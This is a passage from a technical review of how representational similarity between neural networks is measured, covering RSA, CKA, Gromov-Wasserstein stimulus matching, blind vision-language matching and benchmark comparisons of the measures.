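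The RSA result also limits one possible explanation for the difference between neighbours and distances. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive learners trained on the same data with different objectives. With enough data, the squared distances $D$ in one become $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$ in the other, where $t$ is the temperature constant. At $t=0.1$, squared distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. This compresses long distances but keeps all distances in the same order, so the learners have the same neighbours, the same spanning tree and a Spearman RSA of 1, while their CKA is below 1.

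If vision and language models differed only in this way, RSA scores between them would be as high as between two vision models. The scores are far lower, so the models also differ in which pairs of stimuli they place further apart. Shi and colleagues likewise report that several of their predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet their theorems' assumptions.

Whether models converge also depends on how much realignment one allows before comparing neighbours. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) compares embeddings of the same astronomical objects from two telescope surveys. Neighbour agreement rose more strongly with model size after the two sets of embeddings were aligned with a linear map fitted on separate objects. As models grow, the information they share may therefore increase faster than the similarity of their distances. RSA with Euclidean distance would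 miss part of that gain, because the fitted maps stretched some directions much more than others.

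## Matching stimuli when the pairing is unknown

RSA, CKA and neighbour scores rely on a known pairing of stimuli. Stimulus matching instead recovers the pairing from the two RDMs, and researchers use the true labels only afterwards, to check the result. If vision and language models share a geometry, the distances among images and among words should be enough to work out which images go with the word "cat".

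### Searching over pairings

Take the square of four stimuli and a copy in which b and c have traded labels, which gives an RSA score of −0.5. To recover the pairing, one can compare the two RDMs, $D$ and $D'$, under every possible relabelling:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(D_{ij}-D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\pi$ is a permutation that pairs stimulus $i$ of the first system with row $\pi(i)$ of the second. $D_{ij}$ is the distance between stimuli $i$ and $j$ in the first system, and $D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$ is the distance between their proposed matches in the second. Each term is the squared difference between these two distances.

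With the labels as given, the RDMs differ on four of the six pairs, each time by 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The sum of squared differences counts every pair twice, so it comes to 2.75. Swapping b and c back reduces the sum to 0, as do the seven other relabellings that fit the square's symmetry. The remaining 16 give 2.75.

When we expand the square, the sums of $D_{ij}^2$ and $D'^2_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$ are the same for every permutation, so only the sum of products can change. Minimising the disagreement is therefore the same as maximising the correlation between the matrices, as *RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) points out for standardised matrices. This means the best pairing has the highest RSA score, if RSA uses Pearson's correlation. Matching succeeds only if the correct pairing scores higher than every wrong one, so it can succeed when the correct pairing scores 0.5 and fail when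 it scores 0.9.

This is a quadratic assignment problem, which is much harder than the assignment problem for units. Each pair of units has its own correlation, but when stimuli are paired by their distances, a single pair can't be scored on its own. For example, whether a cluster of cat photographs belongs with the word "cat" depends on which words are assigned to the other clusters. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. A computer can check all of the roughly 3.6 million pairings for ten stimuli, but 93 stimuli have about 10¹⁴⁴.

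### The Gromov-Wasserstein distance

The usual way round this is to allow soft pairings, as in soft matching between units:

$$\mathrm{GW}(D,D')=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\bigl(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\bigr)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}.$$

The plan $\Gamma$ follows the same rules as before, with stimuli in place of units. $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the weight moved from stimulus $i$ of the first system to stimulus $k$ of the second. If the systems have $n$ and $m$ stimuli, each row sums to $1/n$ and each column to $1/m$. The squared term compares the distance between $i$ and $j$ with the distance between $k$ and $l$. The product $\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$ weights each mismatch, so a mismatch counts only if the plan pairs $i$ with $k$ and also $j$ with $l$. If the plan is a permutation divided by $n$, the sum equals the earlier one divided by $n^2$. The relabelled square has a mismatch of 0.17 with the original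 when stimuli are paired by label, but its Gromov-Wasserstein distance from the original is 0.

The objective for soft matching between units is linear in the plan. When the pairing of stimuli is unknown, the objective multiplies entries of the plan by each other, and the problem is no longer convex. In a convex problem, a blend of two plans never has a higher objective than the worse of the two. When the square is compared with itself, pairing every corner with itself gives an objective of 0, and so does pairing every corner with the opposite one, because that is a rotation by 180 degrees. A half-and-half blend of these two plans gives 1, because it sends half of a's weight to a and half to c, and so treats one stimulus as two points that are 2 apart.

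A method that improves the plan step by step can therefore get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the plan worse even though a much better plan exists. Soft pairings do not remove this difficulty. For Euclidean distances, the objective value of a blend of two plans is never lower than the average of their objective values, so when both systems have the same number of stimuli, at least one of the best plans is a permutation.

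Entropy regularisation makes the search easier by minimising the cost minus $\varepsilon H(\Gamma)$. The entropy, $H(\Gamma)=-\sum_{i,k}\Gamma_{ik}\log\Gamma_{ik}$, is largest when the plan spreads every stimulus evenly over all its possible matches. A large $\varepsilon$ smooths out the local minima but favours plans that contain no information about the pairing. For the square, the even plan has a cost of 1.09, and its regularised objective is lower than that of a perfect permutation once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.78. A very small $\varepsilon$ leaves the original problem almost unchanged. No single value is best for all data, so researchers try many, each from a random starting plan. They then compare the resulting plans by cost alone, without the entropy term or the labels, and keep the one with the lowest cost.

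### The matching rate

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance measures how well the shapes of two representations fit, but not whether the pairing is correct. The matching rate measures this as the percentage of stimuli whose largest weight is on the same stimulus in the other system. If the stimuli belong to categories, the category matching rate counts any partner from the right category as correct.

The one-unit layer with nine stimuli in three groups shows how these measures differ from RSA, here with Spearman's correlation:

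| Change in the copy | RSA | Gromov-Wasserstein distance | Matching rate | Group matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second and third groups trade places | 0.22 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| The second and third stimuli in each group trade places | 0.94 | 0 | 33% | 100% |

Both copies occupy the same nine points as the original, so the distance is 0. Matching gives six of the nine stimuli the wrong partner in both copies. The matching rate counts all errors equally, whereas RSA gives more weight to changes that affect the order of many distances. The second row shows the case that concerns users of RSA, where the score is 0.94 even though most individual stimuli are misplaced.

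But two identical systems can also have a low matching rate. For the square and an exact copy, the eight pairings that preserve all the distances put one corner of four in the right place on average. The expected matching rate is therefore 25%, the same as chance, although the RSA score is 1.

### Colour judgments of people and early GPT models

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) used stimulus matching to compare how people and language models judge the similarity of 93 colours. The human participants, 426 with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4, both since replaced, rated the same pairs on the same scale, with each colour given as a hex code, as in web design.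 As a simple baseline, Kawakita and colleagues computed distances in two standard colour spaces: RGB, which describes a colour by its red, green and blue components, and LAB, which is designed so that distances correspond roughly to perceived differences.

They ran the entropic method 500 times for each comparison. (Their formula adds the entropy term instead of subtracting it, which would favour concentrated plans. This is probably a misprint, since a later study from the same group has the minus sign.) The table compares each system with people who have typical colour vision. Random matching would get one colour in 93 right on average, or 1.08%.

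| System | RSA (Spearman) | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.38% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.53% |

LAB is nearly as close to people as GPT-4 is when measured by RSA, but matching pairs 85 colours correctly for GPT-4 and only four for LAB. GPT-3.5 has a lower RSA score than LAB but a higher matching rate, and most of its errors pair a colour with a similar one, while LAB's errors show no such pattern.

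Kawakita and colleagues conclude that matching reveals structure that RSA misses, and that GPT-4's judgments do not simply reflect a standard colour space. GPT-4's success gives the first conclusion some support because it rules out the objection that the human RDM is as symmetric as the square. No system could match such an RDM at 91.4%.

The comparison with LAB and RGB is less secure because it may depend on the scale of the distances. Unlike Spearman's correlation, the Gromov-Wasserstein cost can change when the distances are distorted but stay in the same order. People and both GPT models used a rating scale that stops at 7, so all very different colours get similar ratings, while distances in a colour space can keep growing. The study rescaled each matrix to run from 0 to 1, but this does not correct for a curved relationship between ratings and distances. Replacing the distances with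 their ranks before matching would show how much of the gap remains.

The GPT matrices also contain ratings that the models wrote out, not distances between activations. Kawakita and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 represented colours internally the way its answers suggest. A version of GPT-4 that accepted images had a slightly lower matching rate with colour patches in place of hex codes.

### Objects, by item and by category

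Colours vary continuously, but objects form categories, so a network could agree with people that animals differ from vehicles without agreeing about which animals are most alike. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, tested this with 1,854 objects from the THINGS collection. People had made 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures. The researchers fitted a 70-dimensional embedding to these choices, derived a human RDM from it, and compared that RDM with the final layers of 24 trained image networks and three untrained architectures.

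Supervised networks learned to predict object labels. Self-supervised networks were trained only on images. The contrastive ones learned to represent altered versions of an image similarly, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) learned to fill in hidden patches. A third group started with self-supervised training and then learned labels, and CLIP networks learned to match images with captions. The table gives approximate results for the lowest-cost plans. RSA here uses Pearson's correlation, and the matching rates are for the best networks in each group.

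| Training | RSA | Matching rate | Category matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.5 | 20% or more | 50% |
| Self-supervised, then labels | 0.45 | 10% | Above 40% |
| Supervised | 0.4 | 10% | Above 40% |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 0.4 | Chance | Chance (about 15%) |
| Self-supervised, MAE | 0.1 | Chance | Chance (about 15%) |

Matching rates separate supervised from contrastive self-supervised networks, which RSA hardly distinguishes. The best CLIP network matched 26.2% of the objects, compared with 0.05% by chance, and its errors often paired an object with one of similar meaning. SimCLRv2 ResNet50, a contrastive network, matched none.

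The most convincing comparison is between SimCLRv2 networks before and after they were trained with labels, since the architecture and images stay the same. Two larger versions rose from chance to about 10%. Comparisons between groups are harder to interpret because the networks also differ in architecture and training data. More training data did not reliably help. None of the three best CLIP networks had the largest training set among the CLIP networks with its architecture.

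For many other networks trained with labels or captions, the lowest-cost plan matched objects no better than chance. Takahashi and colleagues therefore also report, for each network, the plan with the highest matching rate among the 500 runs. In these plans, most networks trained with labels or captions matched about 10% of the objects. Contrastive self-supervised networks still matched few individual objects but reached about 25% on categories, compared with 15% for MAE. In a separate clustering analysis, which involves no matching, contrastive networks grouped objects into human-like categories about as well as supervised networks did.

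Choosing the plan by its matching rate requires the labels, so these results show only that one of the search's stopping points lies near the correct pairing, not what can be recovered from the distances alone. By this criterion, the best self-supervised network matched 1.46% of objects, or 27, which Takahashi and colleagues count as chance. But the best of 500 random pairings would usually match only five or six. Self-supervised networks may therefore capture a little item-level structure, though far less than the other networks.

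They attribute the difference between the groups to language, counting object labels as linguistic information. They acknowledge that the odd-one-out task encourages people to judge by meaning more than by appearance, which favours networks trained with words. The networks might rank differently on a task based on visual similarity.

### Matching images with words

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) applied stimulus matching to separately trained vision and language models, a task they call blind matching. For each image class, such as "ship", they averaged the vision model's embeddings of the images, and separately averaged the language model's embeddings of several short texts containing the class name. This gives one RDM per model, with one row per class, and the method has to match the rows of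 one RDM to the rows of the other.

With ten classes, they could check every pairing and be certain of finding the one with the lowest cost. They did this for more than 30 vision models and 27 language models on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, two image collections with the same ten classes. Most combinations of a vision model and a language model exceeded the 10% accuracy expected by chance. The table shows the accuracy of the lowest-cost pairing for the three vision models they studied most closely, each with two language models. DINOv2 is self-supervised and DeiT is supervised.

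| Vision model | CIFAR-10, MPNet | CIFAR-10, RoBERTa | CINIC-10, MPNet | CINIC-10, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 69.5% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| DeiT | 28.5% | 59% | 10% | 40% |
| CLIP | 20.5% | 47% | 50% | 80% |

DINOv2, which was trained without text, matched best, ahead of a model trained on captions. This complicates the claim that fine-grained agreement depends on language, although matching ten broad classes is a much easier test than matching 1,854 objects. The choice of language model mattered as much as the choice of vision model, and RoBERTa did better than MPNet in all six comparisons. The size of the vision model made no clear difference. The results can also depend heavily on which images are used. Each run computed the averages from a random half of the images, and for DINOv2 with MPNet on CIFAR-10, this alone gave the accuracy a standard deviation of 24 percentage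 points.

### The solver and larger problems

For more classes, Schnaus and colleagues adapted a method from operations research, the Hahn-Grant solver. It calculates a lower bound, a value that no pairing's cost can fall below, and raises the bound step by step:

1. Suppose image class $i$ goes with word $j$. The solver finds the cheapest way to pair the remaining classes, counting only the distances that involve $i$ and $j$. This is an ordinary assignment problem.
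2. It repeats this for every $i$ and $j$ and collects the results in a table.
3. It solves one more assignment problem on the table and adds the result to the lower bound.
4. It spreads the costs left over in the table back across the original problem and starts again.

For $n$ classes, each round solves $n^2+1$ assignment problems, or 10,001 for 100 classes. If the bound reaches the cost of a pairing the solver has already found, that pairing is certainly the best. The original method stores $n^4$ numbers, which is 100 million for 100 classes. Schnaus and colleagues reduced this to the order of $n^3$ by storing the costs in terms of the two small matrices they come from. They also start from good pairings found by faster methods and check every pairing the solver produces.

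Their solver proved that its pairings were optimal for problems with up to 40 classes. Above 40, a leading commercial solver produced no answer within an hour and a half. At 100 classes, a large gap remained between the lower bound and the best pairing found.

Accuracy was high for small problems, especially those with fewer than 40 classes, and fell for larger ones. CLIP did best at most sizes, and DINOv2 fell more sharply than the others on CIFAR-100. The researchers used the labels to select, from collections of 100 classes, the subsets for which the two RDMs agreed best under the correct pairing. The results therefore show that some sets of 30 or 40 classes can be matched blindly, but they don't show that a typical set can. CLIP was trained on image-caption pairs, so its success is weaker evidence than DINOv2's that separate training leads to the same geometry.

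### A classifier without labelled images

As a demonstration, Schnaus and colleagues built an image classifier that needs no labelled images. They grouped the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters by their embeddings, matched the cluster centres with the ten class names, and labelled each image with the name matched to its cluster. The best combination, DINOv2 with RoBERTa, classified 51.1% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The method still requires the number of classes and their names.

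At least for DeiT with RoBERTa, most of the errors came from matching rather than clustering, because one wrong match mislabels a whole cluster. That combination reached 45.4% accuracy, but it would have reached 84.6% if the same clusters had been given the correct names.

### What random networks show

To justify using distances, Schnaus and colleagues shuffled a growing share of correctly paired images and captions. Agreement between the two systems fell steadily, as measured by shared neighbours, CKA and the Gromov-Wasserstein cost. This suggests that distances in the two systems are more similar when the stimuli are correctly paired.

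According to a footnote, the same holds for vision networks with random weights, and the appendix shows that it holds even for raw pixels. The agreement is much weaker than for trained networks but falls in the same way. The paper's explanation is that images with related content often have similar colours, such as the green backgrounds of many animal photographs. Random networks inherit this similarity because they roughly preserve the distances between images.

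The shuffling test therefore does not show that a network has learned anything about meaning. Schnaus and colleagues used random networks only in this test, so their results do not show whether such networks could be matched with words. Matching requires the correct pairing to be better than every other pairing, but a falling curve shows only that it is better than an average shuffled one. Blind matching still needs an untrained baseline like the one in the object study, because some agreement comes from the images themselves.

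### Failures of geometry and failures of the solver

When matching fails despite a high RSA score, either some wrong pairing fits the distances at least as well as the correct one, or the solver missed the best pairing. The ten-class problems include clear cases of both, because the best pairing is known:

| Problem | Method | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and RoBERTa, CIFAR-10 | Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein | 1.31 | 33.5% |
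| DINOv2 and RoBERTa, CIFAR-10 | Best possible | 0.32 | 100% |
| DeiT and MPNet, CINIC-10 | Local search | 0.35 | 55.5% |
| DeiT and MPNet, CINIC-10 | Best possible | 0.27 | 10% |

In the first problem, the geometry is good enough for a perfect match, but the entropic method fails to find it. In the second, a better solver makes the result worse because the distances fit a wrong pairing better than the correct one. The pairing that minimises the matching objective gets one class in ten right, while a local search that stopped before reaching that minimum got more than half right.

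This casts some doubt on the low matching rates for colours and objects, since both studies used the entropic method. In the tests by Schnaus and colleagues, that method found the best pairing in most runs for only two of twelve ten-class problems. The colour and object studies searched more thoroughly, with 500 runs per comparison, but their problems were far larger. When the labels are known, a simple check is to compute the cost of the correct pairing. If it is lower than the cost of the plan that the solver found, the solver failed, but if it is higher, even a perfect solver would not have returned the correct pairing.

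Zhao and colleagues give a formula that separates the causes of failure. If the solver returns the pairing $\hat\pi$, then

$$\text{number of wrong pairs}\;\le\;\frac{\bigl(\lVert E\rVert+\sqrt{\lVert E\rVert^2+2\eta}\,\bigr)^2}{\kappa}.$$

$E$ is the difference between the two matrices under the correct pairing. For standardised matrices, $\lVert E\rVert^2$ is proportional to one minus their correlation, so it is smaller when the RSA score is higher. The solver's error, $\eta$, is how far the score of $\hat\pi$ falls below that of the correct pairing. The last quantity, $\kappa$, depends on only one system. It is the smallest change, per stimulus moved, that any wrong relabelling makes to that system's matrix.

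For the square, $\kappa$ is 0, because a symmetry moves the labels without changing any distance. The formula then sets no limit on the errors, however high the RSA score is. The same RSA score can be enough to match an irregular set of stimuli but not a nearly symmetric one, so it is risky to compare matching rates across sets of stimuli. Within one set, as in the colour study, the comparison is fairer, but $\eta$ can still differ between systems.

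### Changing the distances

The third way to improve matching, besides a better solver or less symmetric stimuli, is to change what the matrices contain. Zhao and colleagues suspected that vision and language models often agree on the order of similarities but not on their values. They proved that if two systems put all pairs of at least three stimuli in the same order, without ties, then matching by ranks has the correct pairing as its only solution. (The square does not qualify, because its four sides are tied.)

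Their method, RankAlign, replaces every similarity with a score based on its rank among all pairs and its rank among each class's own neighbours. On CIFAR-100, with CLIP and a sentence-embedding model, it changed the accuracy of the solver by Schnaus and colleagues as follows:

| Classes | Raw similarities | RankAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 98% |
| 70 | 42% | 91% |
| 100 | 15% | 79% |

The 100-class problem uses the whole collection, so the result doesn't depend on choosing favourable subsets. The solver and its five-minute time limit were the same, so much of the earlier failure must have come from the raw values. The new matrices may also be easier to search, since a fast entropic solver's score rose from 1% to 69% on the same 100 classes.

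Ranking alone probably does not explain the gain. RankAlign also stretches the differences among the most similar pairs, so close neighbours count for more. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues tried quantile normalisation, which also removes differences of scale by giving both matrices the same set of values, but it never exceeded 7%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because in that test the raw similarities reached only 1% with 50 classes, compared with 77% in the main results. If the extra weight on close neighbours explains the gain, the result fits the earlier finding that vision and language models agree on neighbours more than on distances.

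### From classes to individual images

Averaging hundreds of images into one point per class removes most of the variation between them. A follow-up paper, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, October 2026), matched individual images with individual captions. Its method, GeoWarP, first sorts each set into 30 clusters and finds the pairing of cluster centres with the highest CKA, which is again a quadratic assignment problem. It repeats this 30 times on random samples and combines the results to make a rough pairing of images with captions. It then alternates between fitting a rotation to the current pairs and pairing the stimuli again after the rotation.

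GeoWarP was tested on 21 combinations of vision and language models, using the COCO collection of captioned photographs. On average, 15.4% of the candidates were closer to a stimulus than its true partner was, compared with 50% by chance and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. At 15.4%, the true partner would rank about 155th among 1,000 candidates, so GeoWarP finds the right region but rarely the exact caption. When the images and captions came from different collections and the data contained no true pairs, the average was 23.6%, still better than chance.

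This coarse alignment is good enough to sort images into broad classes. GeoWarP reached 69.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.3% for the 2025 classifier using the same vision and language models. A few known pairs help a great deal. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's error was at least 14 times lower than the best competing method's.

When Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues varied the parts of their method, the quality of the solution to the cluster-matching problem made the most difference. Across pairs of models from seven scientific fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, alignment was also better when the models' geometries were more similar, as measured by CKA (absolute rank correlation 0.82). But computing CKA requires known pairs, which blind matching is meant to do without. They regard predicting success from unpaired data alone as an open problem.

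## Running many measures on the same networks

Most of the evidence for a similarity measure comes from the paper that introduced it, in which the measure's developers usually also chose the test and a few competitors. A handful of studies have instead run many existing measures on the same networks. To score the measures, researchers need an independent criterion for which networks are similar, and the ranking depends heavily on that criterion.

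### Testing measures against function

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two requirements from statistical tests. A measure should respond to changes that alter what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a form of CCA that weights each correlation by how much of the activations it accounts for.

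The first check used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed and so should count as similar. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, giving a smaller distance between the two seventh layers than between the seventh layer and layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

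In the second check, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance from the original representation exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from two different seeds. Before any deletion, a linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

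| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The square of four stimuli shows why CKA does badly here. When unit 1 is tripled, as in the earlier example, unit 2 carries only 10% of the variance. Deleting unit 2 then makes stimuli b and d evoke the same response, so no later layer can distinguish them. But CKA between the layer before and after the deletion is still 0.994. The squared Procrustes distance, after scaling both matrices to the same size, is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the mean CCA correlation over the two original units falls from 1 to 0.5. RSA with Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation stays at exactly 1, because the deletion doesn't change the order of the distances.

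If two representations have the same components with strengths $a_i$ and $b_i$, Procrustes distance adds up $(a_i-b_i)^2$, while the numerator of CKA adds up $a_i^2b_i^2$, which the largest components dominate. CCA does not depend on the strengths, so noise in tiny components counts as much as a change in large ones. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is why CCA exaggerates the difference between networks trained from different random seeds.

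They then turned the two checks into a general procedure. From a set of representations, it takes the one with the best performance on some task as a reference. For each of the others, it records the distance from the reference and the gap in performance, and the measure's score is the rank correlation between the two. The table gives Spearman correlations for language models:

| What varies | Performance on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
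|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Linear classification of question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Linear classification of film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical questions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

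Procrustes distance never came last, and Ding and colleagues recommend it for this consistency. The measures' averages over their language tests are close, though (0.58, 0.56 and 0.54). For image networks trained from different seeds, neither Procrustes distance nor CKA predicted accuracy on corrupted images, with correlations of 0.06 or less. Khandait and Gerken later reported their best results for alternating diffusion on the tests in the last two rows of the table.

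The third row undermines the study's first check. The row's 100 models differed only in their fine-tuning seed and performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary sentences, and PWCCA predicted them best. So some of the sensitivity to seeds that had looked like a fault reflected real differences in function.

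### ReSi: six tests for 24 measures

Ding and colleagues did not test RSA. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) ran 24 measures, including RSA, on 14 architectures and seven datasets covering images, text and graphs. In the graph tasks, a network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. These graphs are input data, not the neighbour graphs that some measures build.

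ReSi has six tests, each with its own notion of the right answer:

| Test | How the networks differ | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Training seed | Give lower similarity to pairs with a larger accuracy gap |
| Output | Training seed | Give lower similarity to pairs whose predictions differ more, input by input |
| Random labels | Share of training labels replaced at random | Rate networks with the same share as more similar than others |
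| Shortcuts | How reliably an artificial clue in the training data reveals the label | Rate networks trained with equally reliable clues as more similar than others |
| Augmentation | How heavily training altered the inputs | Rate networks with the same amount of alteration as more similar than others |
| Layers | Depth within one network | Rate nearby layers as more similar than distant ones |

The first two tests take their ground truth from the networks' predictions. The other four take it from how Klabunde and colleagues built the networks, or from the order of the layers. Every test except the last compares only the final hidden layer.

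For the accuracy and output tests, the score is a rank correlation over the 45 pairs among ten networks. For the three tests with groups of networks, the main score is the area under the precision–recall curve. This curve shows what share of the pairs are from the same group as pairs are added from most to least similar. A score of 1 means every same-group pair ranks above every other pair. The score for guessing depends on the number of groups. It is about 0.17 with five groups of five networks, where 50 of the 300 pairs share a group, and about 0.44 with two groups.

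Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures for each combination of test, dataset and architecture and then ordered them by median rank. The table gives the positions of selected measures, with 1 as the best of 24:

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Procrustes distance, sizes normalised | 10 | 7 | 6 |
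| Procrustes distance, sizes kept | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Jaccard similarity of neighbours | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Second-order cosine similarity | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Representation Topology Divergence | 4 | 20 | 9 |
| Linear regression | 14 | 13 | 10 |
| Semi-matching of units | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| One-to-one matching of units | 15 | 15 | 19 |

No measure did best on every test, and most varied widely from test to test. Klabunde and colleagues recommend neighbour measures for graphs, CKA or distance correlation for language, and Jaccard similarity for vision. Distance correlation is in the top three in every domain, though they pay this little attention.

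Williams showed that one version of RSA is equivalent to linear CKA. Distance correlation is the same as that version except that it does not square the distances, so large distances dominate less. For the square and its copy with unit 1 tripled, distance correlation is 0.90 and CKA is 0.78. Klabunde and colleagues tested the 2008 form of RSA, which ranked thirteenth in vision. RSA with Euclidean distance might have ranked differently.

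Small differences in rank mean little. ReSi includes two forms of normalised Procrustes distance, one of which expresses the distance as an angle. Both forms put all pairs of networks in the same order, so they should score alike on every test, but they rank third and sixth in vision.

ReSi's results for unit matching also need careful interpretation, because its one-to-one version picks partners greedily. This can miss the best overall pairing, as it did in the small table of two-unit layers. ReSi does not include the soft matching distance.

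A measure's rank on a single test can differ greatly from its overall rank, even within one architecture. In Klabunde and colleagues' results for ResNet18 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, semi-matching was the best measure on the output test, with a correlation of 0.45, although it ranks twentieth in vision overall. RSA scored only 0.12 on that test, but it was the best measure for separating levels of augmentation (0.98) and tied for first on the layer test (0.97).

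Normalisation can also reverse a result. For the graph network GraphSAGE on one dataset, Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in output when both matrices were scaled to the same size, and −0.18 when they kept their original sizes. On the random-label test, keeping the original sizes raised the score from 0.43 to 0.62.

Representation Topology Divergence correlated well with disagreement between networks' predictions in its developers' reported results. In the three worked examples of ReSi's output test, its correlation with differences in output was 0.33 for BERT but −0.14 for GraphSAGE and −0.18 for ResNet18. The original finding does not seem to hold for networks that differ only in their seed.

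A measure can score high on a test with groups without comparing representations in any detail. One of the 24 measures computes a single number for each network, the average cosine between each stimulus's response and the mean response, and takes the difference between the two networks' numbers. This measure ranks last on graphs and near the bottom in vision. But it scored 0.96 at sorting BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, compared with 0.48 for RSA and 0.59 for CKA, apparently because memorising random labels changes how tightly the responses cluster around their mean. The layer-identification test has the same weakness.

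### Telling model families apart

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) used families of vision models as the ground truth in *Measuring the Measures*. They compared 35 networks trained on ImageNet, from six families: supervised convolutional networks, self-supervised convolutional networks, supervised vision transformers, self-supervised vision transformers, and two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin. By this standard, a good measure gives high similarity within a family and low similarity between families.

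Their main score is d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarities within a family or between two families. If similarities average 0.8 within a family and 0.6 between families, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05, d′ is 4. Wu and colleagues added two other scores. The silhouette score compares each network's average distance to its own family with its average distance to the other one. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random pair from one family is more similar than a random pair from two families, so guessing gives 0.5.

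| Measure | d′ | Silhouette | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.79 | 0.51 | 0.912 |
| Soft matching | 3.61 | 0.29 | 0.909 |
| Procrustes | 3.20 | 0.21 | 0.899 |
| Linear regression | 2.38 | 0.13 | 0.811 |

Among the three measures that fit a map between units, stricter maps give better separation. Wu and colleagues conclude that strict maps preserve features specific to a family, which a flexible map can remove. Their conclusion is convincing for linear regression, which is clearly last on all three scores.

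RSA's lead over soft matching is less secure. The average d′ covers 15 pairs of families, and soft matching separated eight of them better than RSA did. Soft matching also exceeded a d′ of 2, the conventional level for strong discrimination, for 11 pairs, compared with nine for RSA. The wide gap in silhouette scores may come partly from the scale of the measures, because adding the same constant to every distance lowers the silhouette score without changing which networks are closest. Adding a constant does not change ROC-AUC, and the top three measures have ROC-AUC scores within 0.013 of one another.

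RSA did worst with the self-supervised transformers, where its d′ was at most 1.88 against every other family. This family contains three contrastive or related models and two masked autoencoders. In the study of 1,854 objects by Takahashi and colleagues, masked autoencoders agreed with human judgments far less than contrastive networks did, so the two types probably represent images differently. A measure that detects this difference finds lower and more variable similarity within the family. This lowers its d′, which is calculated as if the family labels were correct even where the families are mixed.

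### Agreement with behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, argue that a measure should detect the differences between networks that show up in their behaviour. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of 19 vision models and compared the classifiers' decisions on 20 sets of images. Seventeen sets kept familiar object categories but altered the images, for example into sketches or silhouettes. The other three introduced new tasks involving textures, flower species and faces.

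They compared behaviour in several ways, including how similar the models' confusion matrices were and whether the models got the same images right. These behavioural measures agreed well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.85, while the eight representational measures had an average correlation of only 0.58. Bo and colleagues then correlated each representational measure's table of similarities between models with the average behavioural table:

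| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Procrustes, CKA and RSA stood out from the other five measures, which also included soft matching, semi-matching and mKNN.

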